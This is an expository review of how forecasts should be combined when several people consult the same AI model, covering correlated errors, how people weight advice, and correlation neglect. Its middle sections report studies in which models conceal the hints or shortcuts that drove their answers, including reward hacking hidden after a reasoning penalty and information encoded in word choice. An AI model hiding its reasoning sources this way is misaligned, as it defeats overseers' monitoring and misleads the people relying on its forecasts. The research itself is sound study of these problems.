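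In this model, a forecaster whose forecasts vary more has more information, whereas in the thermometer account extra variance is only noise. Suppose half of all events in some category happen. Someone who knows only this always forecasts 50%, so their forecasts have a variance of 0. A calibrated forecaster who answers 30% half the time and 70% the other half has a variance of 0.04. Someone who always knows the outcome has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible. The expected Brier score is 0.25 minus the variance, so the three forecasters score 0.25, 0.21 and 0.

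The covariance of two people's forecasts measures the overlap in the information they used, rather than in the information available to them. For example, the students who guessed people's weights all saw the same photographs but could attend to different features.

The framework also shows why averaging can fail when people know different things. Suppose the economy usually adds 50,000 jobs a month. An AI has evidence for 20,000 more than usual, and all three members of a group know this. One member also has private evidence for another 10,000, and the other two each have separate private evidence for another 5,000. Their forecasts are 80,000, 75,000 and 75,000, with an average of about 76,700. Someone who knew everything would forecast 50,000 + 20,000 + 10,000 + 5,000 + 5,000 = 90,000, more than any member did. The average includes the AI's evidence in full but only a third of each private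 piece.

Satopää and colleagues cite a general result that no weighted average of several calibrated forecasts is optimal, however their information overlaps, except in the trivial case where one forecast gets all the weight. When the forecasts are probabilities, the average is underconfident. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, explains that greater diversity in a crowd makes the average more underconfident. Statisticians often respond by moving the average further from 50%, which they call extremizing.

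Extremizing is risky when people have used the same AI. If most of the six colleagues' 70% comes from one AI's answer, moving it to 80% makes the double counting worse. But in the jobs example, the initial forecasts would have averaged 56,700, so moving the assisted average back toward them would take it further from the best forecast. The right direction to adjust a group forecast depends on how much of the AI's information people already had and how much they know that the AI doesn't.

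Under the framework, all disagreement comes from differences in information, but people also disagree because they are careless or misjudge the evidence. For forecasts of single events, Satopaa (2022), in *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, proposed treating excessive disagreement as noise and the rest as differences in evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* similarly separates two influences on the effect of an AI's help when one person consults it, which are how much the AI adds to what the person already knows and the mistakes the person makes in using it.

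### How much AI errors spread to people

Switching to another AI may not restore much independence. In Spiro's study, the errors of the three models had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models might have learned in training. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

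Spiro also tested whether such errors had reached the Metaculus crowd, using 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move toward the language models' forecasts (correlation 0.20), but it also moved toward the truth, as crowds do when news arrives.

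After Spiro controlled for the movement toward the truth, the crowd moved up by only an extra 0.23 points when the models' forecast was 10 points above the crowd's (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.73). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The test was also indirect, because Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025 and people in early 2023 were using a much weaker ChatGPT. We can't tell from this result whether the AI systems of 2026, which forecast about as well as the best people, influence crowds.

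A third test compared the biases of people and models by subject. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of technology events by 25.0 points, and the models by 24.9. Across five subjects, the correlation between the two sets of biases was 0.87 for these questions and −0.28 for questions resolved after the launch. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. Five subjects are too few to establish this, and the change in the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.92).

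If Spiro is right, people's initial forecasts would already contain some of the AI's errors, so the correction would leave more error than if the errors were independent. Suppose that in the group of ten, every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, including each person's with the AI's. The manager should still move the assisted average 9/11 of the way back, but this only reduces the error variance from 0.42 to 0.27, compared with 0.091 in the independent case.

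*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI help in forecasting, which used an earlier generation of models. The 991 participants forecast six quantities in November 2023, including a stock index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. Some could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model told not to forecast.

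The average error was 24% lower for people with the good assistant than for the control group, and 28% lower for people with the deliberately bad one. The researchers also found no sign that AI help made the group forecast worse. When they used the median forecast for each question, the error scores were 0.52 with the good assistant, 0.41 with the bad one and 0.55 in the control group.

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on these results. The researchers suspect that many people confused it with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, the group scores were 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.28 with the bad one and 0.15 in the control group. The bad assistant had still improved people individually, from an average error of 0.67 to 0.47, but the group's score was now worse. This matches the pattern in the illustration, though it comes from five questions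 and an unplanned analysis.

It is also unclear how well these scores measure the group's forecast. The paper describes taking the median of each "dependent variable", which could mean the median of people's errors instead of the error of their median forecast. If one person is 10 too high and another is 10 too low, their median error is 10, but their median forecast is right. Schoenegger and colleagues concluded only that AI help did not consistently make the group less accurate.

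Consulting the same AI may also hurt real crowds less than the ten people in the illustration, because real people's errors are already correlated. Suppose each person's error variance is 1 and the correlation between people's errors is r. The error variance of a very large group's average then approaches r. If everyone averages their forecast with that of the same AI, which is as accurate as they are and has independent errors, it approaches (r + 1)/4. The AI therefore makes the group's average worse only if r is below one third. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, just below that threshold, so an AI somewhat more accurate than the people could make up for the loss of independence.

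### Combining people and AI models separately

A manager can avoid the problem by asking people for forecasts before they consult an AI, asking the AI separately and combining the answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and accepts or rejects it. Combining independent judgments was more accurate in all ten datasets examined. The paper notes that people often ignore accurate advice and rely too much on inaccurate advice.

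AI forecasts also seem to improve less when the models see a human forecast than when the two forecasts are simply averaged. In Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues' *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, the median forecast of twelve language models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. In a second study, showing models the human median improved their forecasts by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and AI forecasts worked better.

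The AI's weight in the group forecast should depend on its accuracy. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), the best combination gave the human crowd four times the weight of the AI system and improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.149 to 0.146. Adding human judgment to a stronger AI can lower accuracy, as it did in a case described in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*. If a person and an AI have independent errors, a simple average is worse than the AI alone whenever the AI's error variance is less than a third of the person's. The person's forecast is still useful in that case, but it should get less than half the weight.

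It may also be worth including people, since they add diversity. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, found that averaging language models' answers reduced their biases, but significant biases remained. In groups that also included people, averages with weights that varied from case to case left no statistically significant bias.

There are several methods for combining AI forecasts with one another. In the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), several AI agents search the news and forecast the same event. A supervisor agent then reconciles their forecasts and, unlike an average, can examine why they differ. Finally, a statistical step corrects the result for typical biases of language models.

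Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, instead used past questions to learn how to weight forecasts from 15 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. He told the models to answer from memory, without searching the internet. He fitted the weights on 160 older questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and tested them on 94 newer ones. The weighted combination was more accurate than every individual model and simple methods such as the mean and median. A neural network that could combine the forecasts in more complicated ways did no better. All of the models were still substantially less accurate than the market.

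Douven also found that old questions are a poor measure of a model's accuracy. On the full set of questions, the large commercial models appeared to be 35.8% more accurate than the small ones, but on questions resolved after every model's training had ended, they were only 8.9% more accurate. Some of the large models had probably learned the answers to older questions in training. A manager who used old questions to decide how much weight to give an AI would therefore give it too much, and the corrected forecast would stay too close to the AI's answer.

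## Whether an AI can say where its confidence came from

The manager could also ask the AI model why it gave the rate cut an 80% chance. It might reply that the central bank's minutes and the latest inflation figures both point to a cut. The reply could be true and still not identify the source of the forecast. Suppose the model had opened five web pages: the minutes, the inflation release, two news articles and a page showing the price of interest-rate futures. If it would have answered 60% without the futures price, but still 80% with any one of the other pages missing, then the futures price changed its answer. A list of the pages it opened would include all five, a test that removed one page at a time would identify the futures price, and the model's reply would mention only the minutes and the inflation figures.

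*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for recording what AI agents do. It distinguishes between what happened during a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports the outcome. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. To avoid double counting, the manager mainly needs to know what influenced the outcome.

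### Planted hints

Researchers usually don't know what influenced a model's answer, so they add an influence of their own. They ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch. They then check whether the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions using the hint.

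In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether AI models acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in those tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size. The improvement since 2025 may not be real. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases in Young's test, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The overall rate also depends on how acknowledgement is judged,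 since a second method put it at 82.6% for the same 10,276 cases.

The differences between kinds of hint are more informative, because several of the hints resemble sources that a forecaster might use.

| Planted hint | Similar source of a forecast | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | Its own previous forecast | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | Another person's forecast | 53.9% |
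| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | A leaked outcome | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | Knowledge of how the forecast will be scored | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | Private information | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge an earlier answer or an expert's opinion, the most ordinary sources in the table. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If forecasting models behave the same way, an accurate market price would be one of the sources they are least likely to mention. However, these experiments used exam questions and puzzles, not forecasts.

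A reader who sees only the final answer learns even less. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so their answers may just have been brief. Either way, if a colleague emails the manager only the model's final answer, the manager misses most of what the model wrote about its source.

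The test has a weakness that could make models look less honest than they are. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so a model that was undecided between two options might have switched for a reason other than the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses a more careful method, in which the model continues its reasoning many times from different points to show where the hint begins to shift the distribution of final answers. The paper also considers that a hint may introduce a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. In that case, no single sentence would reveal the source, even to a reader with the whole chain of thought.

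Text in a model's own reasoning can also influence its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into a model's chain of thought that told it to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some insertions gave a plausible reason and others an outrageous one. The inserted text affected the answers, but the models did not disclose its influence.

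Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, and a third in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A model can repeat a market price without any written steps, but it may need several to combine employment, inflation and past decisions into a forecast. Those steps would then have to contain some of the forecast's real grounds.

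Newer models may need written reasoning less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that readers can learn less about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. It can also complete a much wider range of tasks than before without writing any reasoning. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, although more powerful models do better on them.

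### Training a model not to mention something

Penalising a model for using a bad source can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without access to the written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty changed what the model wrote. The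 run was small and not part of any production model.

A developer who penalised a forecasting system for citing the market price might therefore get a system that still uses the price but no longer mentions it. Withholding the price would be safer. Even if its reasoning isn't penalised, a system may not disclose what it used. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers rewarded models in training for exploiting hints, the models admitted doing so less than 2% of the time.

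### Explanations that change to fit the answer

A model's explanation can also result from its answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026) showed this in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* by intervening inside the models. They studied what happens when a tool, a user or another AI proposes an answer. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when it is 127. In separate trials on the same problems, they measured whether a model could recognise a wrong answer and whether it used that answer anyway.

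Models often took their answers from sources they had correctly said were wrong. On logic problems, they correctly rejected proposed solutions when asked to check them, then adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. On some science problems, the figure reached 99.4%.

Kawada and Kellis then altered the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply. In Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, they found a pattern that encoded the model's verdict on the proposed answer, but strengthening or weakening it left the final answer almost unchanged. In Gemma, a model from Google, the same kind of intervention did change the final answer. When the researchers altered the answer instead, the stated verdict could change afterwards to match it, so in those cases the verdict can't have been the reason for the answer.

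If the rate-cut model works in the same way, asking it whether the futures price influenced its forecast could produce an explanation that fits the 80% whether or not it is true. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in forecasting. They covered more than ten million trials with twelve models, mostly on problems with a definite answer that the model could check, whereas nobody can check a forecast that way until the event has happened.

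A model's reasoning can mislead because it is an explanation written after the fact, and researchers use planted hints to test for this. Davies and Bearman describe two other problems. A model may need to write text to compute its answer even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers test for this by deleting or altering parts of the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse. A model may also encode information in its choice of words where a reader won't notice it, which researchers test for by paraphrasing the reasoning. A good score on planted hints doesn't rule out these two problems, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for all three.

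### Knowledge stored in the parameters

The most obvious source a model leaves out is its training. A language model stores what it learned in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It can't look up which article taught it that central banks rarely surprise markets. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may assert, therefore doesn't assume that anyone can list this knowledge as checkable claims.

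In tests on past events, a model's stored knowledge may include the outcome. Xu and colleagues call this *parametric leakage*. For example, a model asked in December 2026 to "predict" a rate decision from 2024 may reproduce the outcome from its training data, then write a plausible analysis of inflation and employment. They distinguish this from *feature leakage*, in which the data supplied to the forecaster contain information from after the forecast date.

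Searching an AI's written reasoning for signs of memory is a weak test, because a model could remember a result without mentioning it. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), AI agents forecast prices in a replica of a well-known laboratory experiment. The researchers searched each model's 1,800 written justifications for terms that would suggest it remembered the original, such as the names of the experimenters. OpenAI's o3 used "laboratory" 311 times, but in suggesting ways to earn more, and most of the other terms appeared only once or twice. To test memory without relying on the justifications, the researchers also gave the models the experiment's instructions and asked how high the price bubbles had risen.

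Leakage through search is easier to find because retrieved pages often have dates. However, the dates can be wrong, and *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions faulty dates in Google's index as a possible cause of one system's good results. It also reports that the developers of another system found leaks in 1.65% of search results. A forecast may rely on many results, so its chance of including a leak can be much higher. If each forecast used 30 results and the leaks were spread at random, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9835³⁰, or 39%.

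For a meeting that hasn't happened yet, a model's parameters can contain years of commentary, old forecasts and market prices from before the training data ended, but not the outcome. Because the final market price includes later news, Douven compared each model with the price at the model's training cutoff as well as the final price.

This stored knowledge is a shared source even when the model searches for different documents each time. If the four colleagues' conversations had led the model to four separate sets of web pages, their logs would show no overlap, but the model would have interpreted every page using the same parameters. Under He and Yu's cautious rule, two claims count as independent only if each traces back to at least one accepted original source and the two share no such source. An answer from the model's memory has no such source, so it can't count as independent confirmation.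 He and Yu designed the rule for claims about an agent and its user, but it would prevent the same mistake here.

### Copying a market price

The other likely undeclared source is someone else's forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model can pick up human forecasts from its training data or its searches, even if nobody supplies them. If those include the market's forecast, comparing the model with the market is circular.

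Copying is easier to measure on ForecastBench, where many models are given the market price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that GPT-4.5's forecast matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, with a median difference of half a percentage point. The prices were typically ten days old when the forecasts were due, so copying a newer price would have been better.

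Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used a better test of influence. ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus compared the results on the benchmark's accuracy index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores about 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The price therefore accounted for nearly all of the models' skill on these questions, and their departures from it made the forecasts worse on average.

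Similarity to the market price is weaker evidence that a system copied it. Among 531 sets of forecasts, Dominus found 77 whose correlation with the price was above 0.95. But a good forecaster with independent information would also tend to agree with an accurate price, and some systems may have looked up a live price themselves. So Dominus claims only that the forecasts resemble prices, not that the systems copied them. The human superforecasters also saw the price, and some disclosed this. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

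A forecast can be close to the market price and still add information to it. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measured this with 370,972 forecasts from ForecastBench. It compared predictions based on the price alone with predictions based on both the price and the AI forecast. Including the AI forecast raised the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened by about 0.001, equivalent to putting 0.1% more probability on the true outcomes. This gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026.

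For superforecasters, the increase was about 0.09, or roughly 9% more probability. That figure comes from 23 people in one round, and Vaticinus develops its own forecasting systems. The analysis also found that models added no more when their prompts left out the price. These models seem to have had little independent information to lose, so copying the price isn't the whole explanation.

Systems that do their own research may add more. Alur and colleagues combined their news-searching system's forecasts with prices from liquid markets, where many people trade. The best combination gave the system's forecasts about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either source alone. On ForecastBench questions, the price added nothing to the system's forecasts. The system may have had more information than the market, or it may have found the price in its searches and used it well.

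*TimeSeek* (2026) found low to moderate correlations (0.19 to 0.41) between the size of AI models' errors and the size of the market's. Hard questions lead to large errors for everyone, so these correlations could arise even if the models didn't copy the market. AI forecasters evidently differ in how much they rely on the market price, and a manager can't assume that a particular one has merely repeated it.

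### What a log can and cannot show

A log of searches and tool calls avoids some of the problems with self-report because ordinary software can write it while the system runs, without relying on the model's memory or explanation. A complete log would show that the rate-cut model opened the futures page at 9:14, which version of the page it received and whether all four colleagues' conversations led to the same page. It could also show that a model had retrieved an article dated after the forecast. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, by Wen and Gui, proposes building such a record into tests of AI forecasters so that reviewers can examine how a forecast was made as well as its score.

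But a log doesn't show how the model used the inputs it lists. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to follow a source document but overrode it. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains, the model argued that the document was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and depart from the document without saying so. A log would list the document as an input in all of these cases, so anyone who read the log as a list of the answer's sources would be wrong.

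Wang and colleagues treat a path from a document to a conclusion as a *candidate link* when nobody has established that the document supports the conclusion. If a log records every channel, it can show that a model didn't retrieve a page during a run. The page may still have influenced the model, which could have read it in training or found an article that repeats it.

Logs are also only as trustworthy as the people who keep them. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few reported logs that reveal tampering or that an outside party can verify. If the forecaster can edit the log before handing it over, it is still declared provenance. Even an authentic log shows only where a document came from, and He and Yu point out that an authenticated source can be inaccurate.

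To measure a source's influence, the manager would have to run the model again without it. In the opening example, the forecast was 80% with the futures price and 60% without it. If the price implied a probability of 85%, including it moved the forecast 20 of the 25 points from 60% to 85%, a weight of advice of 0.8. This applies the method of ForecastBench's paired runs to a single forecast. The manager needs the log to know what to remove, but doesn't need the model to explain its forecast.

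One rerun isn't enough, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt. If those answers have a standard deviation of 5 points, 50 runs with the price and 50 without would estimate the difference with a standard error of 1 point.

Removing one page at a time can also miss a source that appears twice. If one of the news articles had quoted the futures price, the forecast might stay near 80% when the manager removed either page and fall to 60% only when both were gone. Testing every combination of five pages would take 32 sets of runs, or 1,600 runs at 50 each. None of these runs would remove what the model had learned about central banks in training.

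## How people respond when told where a forecast came from

Learning the source of a forecast makes people more accurate only if they adjust their beliefs by roughly the right amount. A manager who learns that four colleagues asked the same AI model might count their forecasts as little more than one, still count them as four, or disregard them because they came from a machine. Psychologists have studied such reactions in experiments where people make an estimate, receive advice and then estimate again. Many of these experiments measured only how much people trusted or followed the advice, and fewer checked whether their estimates became more accurate.

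### Measuring the influence of advice

Researchers usually calculate the weight of advice as

|final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|.

The formula measures the size of a change but not its direction. A colleague who first forecasts 40,000 new jobs and then reads a forecast of 80,000 gets a weight of 0.3 for moving up to 52,000, but also for reacting against the advice and dropping to 28,000. The formula is also unreliable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. Someone who starts at 79,000, reads 80,000 and then moves to 83,000 for an unrelated reason gets a weight of 4. Some researchers therefore leave out cases where the advice and the initial estimate are close, and cap the weight at 1.

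If a person's errors are independent of the adviser's, the best weight to give the advice is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Someone whose error variance is three times the adviser's should therefore give the advice a weight of 0.75, regardless of its source.

### The label "AI" or "human"

Two findings about algorithmic advice seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported *algorithm aversion*. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*. Participants gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

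The experiments differ partly in whether people had seen the algorithm fail. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes aversion to algorithms as a response to observed errors, and appreciation of them as a preference that holds under some conditions. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, this preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

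The subject of the forecast also seems to matter. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people in Japan received advice from AIs that were each right 70% of the time. When a single AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 54% of the time when predicting someone's income, 43% when predicting whether someone would want a second date, and 33% when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The researchers suggest that people resist algorithms on emotional matters and when the stakes are high. Forecasting an interest rate is probably more like predicting income. However, the study had no advisers labelled as human, so it can't show that people were reacting to the AI label.

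People can also trust an adviser more without acting differently. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to make a donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. The chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, so the ratings may reflect what they wrote and not just that they were AIs. The experiment did not compare accuracy.

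Liu and Sinchaisri measured accuracy in an online game with 69 participants from a university course. The players forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant, saw a recommendation labelled as coming from a "company AI", a "personal AI" or a "human expert", and then forecast again. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. They calculated the weight of advice in two ways.

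| Label on the advice | One weight fitted to all revisions | Average of each person's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The company AI had the most influence by the first method and the least by the second. The first method is more sensitive to rounds in which the advice was far from the initial forecast. For example, if someone moves 2 units toward advice 10 units away and 80 units toward advice 100 units away, their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, but the single weight that best fits both revisions is 0.79. The confidence intervals for the three labels overlapped widely, and everyone saw the labels in the same order on the same tasks. The results therefore don't show that any label is more persuasive than another.

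When players received advice from both AIs, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own initial forecast, 0.37 to the company AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. A player who started at 400, then read 500 from the company AI and 600 from the personal AI, would therefore settle on 493. In this part of the game, the average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 after players saw the advice. Some of that improvement may have come from thinking about the question again, but the game had no comparison group that revised without advice to test this.

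Keeping a third of the weight on an initial guess can be costly. In a later part of the game, the researchers sometimes set the company AI's recommendation to cancel out the personal AI's error. If the personal AI was 50 too high, the company AI was 50 too low, so the average of the two was exactly right. (This was possible only because the researchers already knew the answers.) The players' forecasts were still off by 24.9 on average. A player's remaining error is

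(w₀ × error of the initial forecast) + (w_P − w_C) × error of the personal AI,

where w₀, w_P and w_C are the weights on the initial forecast, the personal AI and the company AI. If both the initial forecast and the personal AI are 50 too high, the weights above give (0.35 × 50) − (0.09 × 50), so the player ends up 13 too high. Without the adjustment to the company AI's advice, the average error was 30.3, but the difference could be due to chance.

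### Stated confidence and a visible track record

Forecasters who don't disclose their source can still say how sure they are. People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the *confidence heuristic*. This is reasonable if confident people tend to be right, but it also rewards forecasters who exaggerate their confidence.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether a track record removes the reward for sounding confident. Participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their head and shoulders, with help from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and stated a level of confidence in it, averaging 95% for some advisers and 30% for others. Some advisers were right about all of the first five photographs and others about none. Confidence and accuracy varied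 independently, so a confident adviser was no more likely to be right.

In the first experiment, 184 participants learned the correct answer after each of those five photographs. They gave accurate advisers a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and the advisers' confidence made no significant difference to the weight. Overconfidence did harm advisers' reputations, as participants gave confident advisers who were wrong an average rating of 2.23, compared with 2.84 for hesitant advisers who were equally wrong.

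In the second experiment, 377 participants saw their adviser's results for free, could pay to see them or had no access to them.

| Access to the adviser's results | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to hesitant advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference was statistically significant in the other two groups, but not when the results were free. People with no access to the results gave wrong advice about as much weight as correct advice (0.79 and 0.77). Sah and colleagues measured how much the advice influenced people, not the accuracy of their final estimates, but people who can't tell good advice from bad are unlikely to use it well.

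Offering the results for sale did not solve the problem, because people bought them on only about 22% of occasions, and 56% of people never did. The price was one lottery ticket, and a participant could earn at most two per photograph. An adviser's confidence also discouraged checking, since only 35% of people with a confident adviser ever bought the results, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. People who never paid gave confident advisers a weight of 0.83 and hesitant ones 0.42. Those who paid at least once gave both nearly equal weight, but they may have differed in other ways from those who never paid.

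Requiring a little effort can have a similar effect. In ten rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, players had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They tried to enter the code in 53.6% of rounds when it had four characters and in 42.4% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 players never obtained the advice in any of these rounds. If a firm puts its forecasters' sources or track records behind a link, many readers will probably not open it.

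People's ratings of an adviser were also a poor guide to how much they would follow the advice. Participants who couldn't see any results rated a confident, accurate adviser at 3.54, while those who saw the results for free rated the same adviser at 4.41. Yet the two groups gave the advice nearly the same weight (0.89 and 0.84). Asking people how much they trust a labelled forecast could therefore give the wrong idea of how the label affects their use of it.

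Track records are harder to use in real forecasting. The participants learned within minutes whether the adviser was right, and advisers were either always right or always wrong. A central bank may decide on rates only eight times a year, so a useful track record takes years to build. Confidence is also harder to separate from the forecast when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Someone who gives a rate cut a 95% chance is both predicting the cut and claiming to know a lot about it. Until there are enough outcomes to check, a forecaster can look well informed by exaggerating the probability.

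### Hearing one source several times

The manager's main problem is that four forecasts share a source. In the usual experiment on this problem, researchers tell people exactly how several reports overlap, then test whether they allow for the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people fail to do so.

Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average but contained random error. One group received all four estimates, three of them passed on unchanged by intermediaries. The other group received A's estimate and three averages, each calculated by an intermediary from A's estimate and a different one of B's, C's and D's. Participants knew how the intermediaries worked.

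In Enke and Zimmermann's example, the four computers produce estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group sees 12 from computer A, then 10.5, 11 and 6 from the intermediaries, each the average of A's estimate and one of the other three. A participant who notices that A's estimate is repeated can double each intermediary's report and subtract 12 to recover 9, 10 and 0. Someone who just averages the four visible numbers gets 9.875, because A's estimate then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

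Enke and Zimmermann placed each answer on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the estimate of someone who ignores the overlap completely. The median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones (reported in their appendix). In the example above, the median answer with overlapping reports was 9.2. Participants with overlapping reports also earned less (€10.25 on average, compared with €12.92), so the error made them less accurate, not just more certain.

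Suppose the manager neglected overlap to the same degree in the earlier example, where four AI users predicted a rate cut and two other colleagues predicted none. The correct probability of a cut was 30% if the four had only copied the AI, and treating all six forecasts as independent gave 84.5%. Moving 68% of the way from 30% to 84.5%, measured in log-odds, gives 71%, so the manager would still expect a cut despite knowing about the overlap.

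People differed widely in how they handled the overlap. When the researchers sorted participants into two types, about 17% allowed for the overlap almost perfectly, and the rest had an average score of 0.79. In another version of the experiment, the intermediaries multiplied independent estimates by 1.5, and participants corrected for this almost perfectly. They could undo a distortion in a single report but had trouble noticing that several reports contained the same information.

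The error also appeared in more realistic settings. In their 2013 working paper, Enke and Zimmermann asked people to estimate Germany's economic growth in 2012 from two newspaper articles. The articles reported related forecasts from different research institutes, and many readers again failed to allow for the connection. The researchers also ran markets in which 288 people traded assets whose value depended on the computers' estimates. When traders received overlapping reports, prices were too high if computer A's estimate was high compared with the others, and too low if it was low. Competition and the chance to learn from other traders did not remove the error.

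### Articles that cite the same expert

Most people aren't told the exact rule that connects their sources, but they might notice that several articles quote the same person. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and a second read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one.

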